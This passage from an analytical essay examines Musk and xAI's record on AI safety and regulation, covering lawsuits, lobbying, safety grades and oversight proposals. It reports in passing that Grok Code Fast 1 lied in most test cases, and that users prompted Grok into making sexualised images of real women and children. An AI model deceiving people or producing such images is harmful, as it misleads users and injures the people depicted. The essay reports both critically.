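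The second failure was more harmful. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, many of which appeared publicly on X. Musk said that users sometimes used "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts to get unexpected results, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. X first limited image generation on the platform to paying users, and later said it had stopped Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

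California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. He called the reports "shocking" and the material potentially illegal. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations of X the same month. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised its age checks and content moderation, based on tests of the mobile app, the website and the X account.

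SB 1047 would have covered neither case, because it dealt with catastrophic harms. Some people who worry about human extinction argue that an offensive chatbot is weak evidence about such risks, because the danger depends much more on how capable a model is than on how polite it is.

Critics who count these failures can reasonably answer that a company needs many of the same habits to prevent small failures and large ones, such as testing a change before release and predicting how people will abuse it. In August 2025, a month after the antisemitic posts, xAI still said that having Grok on X helped safety because staff could watch the public use it and respond quickly. That may work for rude posts, but it means learning from accidents, which Musk had told the governors was too slow for AI.

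### Outside grades and former staff

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, has a panel of independent experts grade AI companies in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. Musk donated $10 million to the institute in 2015, so it has no obvious reason to be harsh on his company.

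The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited xAI and four rivals with fuller frameworks but found that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. xAI had removed its numerical thresholds only weeks earlier.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores companies on how well they manage risk, using practices from other safety-critical industries as its model. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. xAI came last, but was only two points behind Google DeepMind and had not yet published its August framework. xAI is well behind the leaders in both sets of grades, and the industry scores badly overall.

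Speaking anonymously to The Verge in February 2026, some who had left xAI gave a bleaker account. They described safety work there as more or less dead, and one said that Musk regarded safety as a kind of censorship. Anonymous complaints from former employees are hard to assess. The cards that xAI published from April onwards show that people there were running safety tests, but not how much influence they had over releases.

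### The European code

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, while Meta refused to sign any.

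This choice fits what Musk has said since 2017, when he told the governors that he opposed over-regulation but wanted rules for AI safety. It also suited xAI commercially, because copyright rules can limit what a company trains on. Signing did affect xAI's June 2026 framework, which takes its four main risks from the safety chapter. In the framework, xAI also refers to "risk tiers" for each danger but does not explain what they are.

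### Musk's reasons for building

Musk has given two main reasons for building the technology he warns about. One is that he can build a safer kind. In April 2023 he said that an AI that tries to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. xAI still describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking" AI.

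The argument has a gap, since a curious machine might study people without caring what happens to them. It also depends on xAI being able to reliably train a model to seek the truth, but Grok Code Fast 1 lied in most of its test cases, and Grok repeated extremist posts after a single bad update. xAI was also once content with a model that lied almost half the time, which is strange if honesty is supposed to keep people safe.

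His other reason is that AI will arrive whether or not he builds it. In June 2025 he told start-up founders that he could be a spectator or a participant, and preferred to participate. This follows from his 2017 argument about companies racing each other, but he concluded then that those companies need outside restraint. By his own reasoning, xAI needs it too, and nobody should rely on the company's good intentions.

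The AI race explains why Musk builds frontier models, but not why xAI published Grok 4's model card six weeks late. xAI said it had already tested the model, so it could have published the results at launch without slowing down much. Its main rivals were in the same race and usually published theirs.

None of this proves that Musk's calls for regulation are insincere. A factory owner can want a limit on smoke for every factory and still not fit filters until the law requires them, because filters cost money that competitors aren't spending. But an owner who also skips the cheap precautions can't credibly claim to be guided by the standard he wants for everyone. xAI rewrote its framework two days before SB 53 took effect and later borrowed terms from the European code, so outside rules seem to have influenced the company at least a little. It therefore matters whether Musk used his access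 to government to get more of them.

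## Musk's dealings with government on AI rules, 2024 to 2026

### The alliance with Trump

Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president in July 2024, six weeks before he endorsed SB 1047, and spent more than $250 million on the election. The two endorsements conflicted on AI regulation. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. The Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* recounts. Musk had many other reasons to back Trump, so his endorsement shows only that keeping Biden's order mattered less to him than those reasons did.

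From January to May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal spending and did not set AI policy. He then fell out publicly with Trump. The Irish Times' *Big Tech bosses court favour with Trumps at White House dinner* (2025) noted his absence from the September dinner, which other technology leaders attended.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. By April 2026 White House officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI bills, according to Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). Musk had left the government months before Trump signed the order, so his former post doesn't show that he supported it, though his company was also fighting state laws.

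### xAI's lawsuits

On 29 December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and violate the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

In April xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. xAI again relied on the First Amendment, arguing that the law would force it to change what Grok tells people. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law in May.

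Neither law had much in common with SB 1047. AB 2013 mainly helps people who want to know whether a company trained on their work or personal data, and Colorado's act dealt with unfair decisions. Someone can want the state to stop a model that helps make a virus and still think both laws misguided. xAI's timing fits that view, because the day after it sued California, it issued the safety framework in which it said it complied with SB 53.

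The California suit is harder to reconcile with Musk's old request for "insight", since AB 2013 only requires companies to disclose information. Trade secrets are a fair reason not to publish details, but a weak reason not to show them to a regulator in confidence, as developers would have done with their full safety protocols under SB 1047. The suit was also in xAI's commercial interest, as was the company's refusal to sign the copyright chapter of the European code.

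### The cancelled signing

In spring 2026 the White House drafted an order on powerful AI models, partly because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had declined to release publicly over safety fears. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) would run the classified tests that set the threshold. The developer could then give officials and "trusted partners" up to 90 days of early access to find and patch security holes, a period that companies reportedly wanted to cut to 14 days. The scheme was voluntary, and one clause ruled out compulsory licensing.

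Trump was due to sign on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Most accounts agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, called him that morning to object. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would eventually become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, also named all three men and said they had won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

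Musk denied it on X. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote, adding that he and Trump spoke only after Trump had declined to sign the order. Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation also took place after that.

Musk's denial deserves some weight because he gave a specific order of events that a phone log or a White House official could contradict. Frazier and Rozenshtein list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft as companies whose leaders the White House invited, but they do not list any of Musk's companies. It would be odd for the head of an AI company to know nothing about an order on frontier models, but it is possible if nobody had consulted him. There is much better evidence against Sacks than against Musk.

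Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. It encourages developers to give the government early access but does not require it, and it again disclaims any licensing scheme, according to DWT (2026), a law firm. If Musk helped stop the May signing, he helped delay a voluntary scheme by twelve days and perhaps helped change its wording.

The episode still matters for judging Musk because the draft was so mild. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that a 90-day wait is a serious drawback in a fast race, and that a secret NSA test could let officials favor some companies over others. But they argued that opponents objected less to coercion than to "the government having any settled role at all". That objection is hard to reconcile with the view Musk put to the governors in 2017.

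### Peer review

Three heads of AI companies had proposals for oversight by July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his on 14 July. He wanted a "Frontier AI Standards Body", funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) noted that the reviews could eventually become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems.

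Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the FAA that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Musk had asked for something close to this in 2017, also using the FAA as an example. But he publicly praised Hassabis's plan instead, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

Later that month, Musk proposed his own plan in an interview with The Economist. Leading AI companies would review one another's most advanced models before release, and governments would step in only if a company failed to deal with a serious concern. As an immediate step, he suggested "some sort of call once every few weeks" to discuss safety and security, as quoted in Webull's *Elon Musk's Pitch for AI Firms To Peer Review Each Other's Models*.

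One advantage of peer review is that a rival's engineers could start testing at once and would have a strong incentive to look hard for faults. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test a frontier model, and government testers struggle to hire them.

They would also have reason to exaggerate the faults they found, since delaying a competitor's model helps their own. Or the companies could quietly agree to go easy on each other. A government waiting for serious complaints would have trouble telling whether a complaint was sincere, or whether silence meant the companies had found nothing serious or had agreed not to report it.

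The threat of government action is also weaker than it looks. In the example of companies A and B, racing gained a company 1 point and the fine was 2 points. If rivals report a dangerous model 70% of the time and the government acts on 70% of the reports, a company that races is fined only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The expected fine is then 0.98 points, so racing still gains the company 0.02 points on average. Each extra step between the danger and the penalty lowers the expected fine further.

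Two weeks earlier Musk had admitted that he was "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and called it the leader in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Under peer review, xAI would have had an early look at the models of companies ahead of it. That would have made those companies wary, though it does not make the proposal insincere.

By mid-September the other companies had turned the idea down, according to the headline of a German report, *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were meanwhile discussing a standards body among themselves.

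### Two weeks in September

Musk spoke by video on 1 September to G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina. He told them new technology should be "default legal", meaning people should be free to use it unless a government has specifically forbidden it. In 2017 he had singled out AI as the exception to that approach.

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported a slowdown. Two days later Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

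Musk's three words were friendlier to a pause than anything he had said since the letter of 2023, but they committed xAI to nothing.

He spoke at more length on 14 September on All-In, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, where he compared oversight of AI to film ratings. The US film industry runs its own ratings, and a studio may release a film without one, though many cinemas will then refuse to show it. Ten days earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the White House was considering two designs for an AI regulator, one like FINRA and the other like the film industry's voluntary scheme. Musk's comparison put him closer to the film-style design, the weaker of the two.

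### The campaign against the standards body

On 17 September The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had each spoken to Trump and opposed a body like the one Hassabis had proposed. *Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang Reportedly Urged Trump to Reject AI Regulator* (Abdullahi, 2026) says they urged him to keep his light-touch approach. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the administration had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI companies. Trump did not go ahead with it.

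The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said the three men worried that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Musk had denied the similar story in May within about a day, but he does not appear to have replied to this one, which is weak evidence that the Journal was right.

The worry had a basis, since those three companies were already discussing a standards body. Whoever writes the tests can favour the kind of model they already build, and a company that isn't involved may learn of a new requirement only when it has to meet it. Federal oversight would have limited this only if officials understood the tests well enough to notice favouritism.

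Accounts differ on when the conversations took place. Abdullahi put them "in recent weeks", while *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) put them in the week before the Journal's report. Politico had already dated one call from Zuckerberg to the week of 17 August, so Abdullahi's earlier, looser dating is more likely to be right, at least for Zuckerberg.

If Duprey is right about the date, Musk lobbied against a regulator in the same week that he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Even if Musk spoke to Trump in August, he had praised the Hassabis plan only weeks before turning against it, or at least against the version the White House was drafting.

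### The accord of 29 September

Trump held a lunch for AI executives at the White House on 29 September and stressed self-regulation over government rules. Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Amodei attended, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). An Associated Press photograph shows Musk beside Trump. He had missed the dinner a year earlier.

The meeting led to a voluntary agreement between the administration and the frontier AI labs. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that the idea came out of a conversation with Zuckerberg. Musk attended the lunch, but that does not establish that he signed the agreement.

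On 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. One was to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). This deadline is not legally binding, whereas SB 1047 would have required such audits by law almost a year earlier. Musk does not appear to have said or done anything notable about the accord between October and early December.

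### Four designs for a referee

The table compares two designs that Musk proposed, one that he endorsed, and the one he praised and then reportedly opposed.

| Design | Who judges | Is it binding? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency Musk described in 2017 | Government regulators | Yes, once they have written rules | Yes, by telling companies to pause |
| SB 1047 (2024) | The company first, then an outside auditor, the attorney general and the courts | Yes | Yes, through a court order |
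| Hassabis's standards body (2026) | A body that AI companies fund and the federal government oversees | Not at first | Not at first, though later rules could restrict access to the most powerful models |
| Musk's peer review (2026) | Rival AI companies | No | Only if the government steps in |

Musk's record partly supports a hostile reading, that he backs oversight in public and blocks it in private. His treatment of the Hassabis body fits this well, because he praised it openly in July and by mid-September had reportedly told Trump to drop it. The reports about the May order would fit too, if they are true. But his public support for oversight had weakened by then. He told ministers that technology should be legal by default and wanted government only as a last resort, so he was open about doubting regulators.

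A kinder reading is that he wants AI to have oversight, but not from a body his rivals run. This matches the reason the Journal's sources gave, and it explains how he could support SB 1047, which would have left final decisions to the state and the courts. It explains peer review less well, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have judged Grok under that plan too, although xAI would also have judged their models.

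Someone who objected only to who ran the standards body could also have asked Trump for a neutral one, such as Amodei's federal agency. The three executives instead leaned towards keeping the existing rules, according to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the Journal's report. The article doesn't separate the three men's views, so this may describe Zuckerberg's better than Musk's.

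Whether Musk helped to stop the May order matters most in choosing between the two readings, but it is also one of the least certain facts. If he did help, distrust of his rivals is a poor excuse, because the NSA would have run the tests that decided which models the order covered. If his denial is true, the case that he blocks oversight in private rests almost entirely on the Hassabis body, to which he had an understandable reason to object.

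xAI's lawsuits are much firmer evidence, since the company filed the complaints in its own name and anyone can read them. They show which laws xAI would spend money to fight. They are weaker evidence of what Musk believes, because lawyers choose the arguments most likely to win, and a company can sue over a badly drafted law while wanting a better one.

Private lobbying could reveal more, since a person has less reason to pose when he expects no audience. But outsiders usually learn of it from people who took part in the dispute. In this case, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted stronger oversight, while Sacks wanted as little as possible. An official on the losing side might find it convenient to blame three billionaires, and one on the winning side might want to show that industry agreed. Articles about the September conversations mostly retell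 the Journal's report, so they add little independent confirmation. Sacks was also pressing Trump in the same direction, so even proof that Musk made the call would not show that it changed the outcome.
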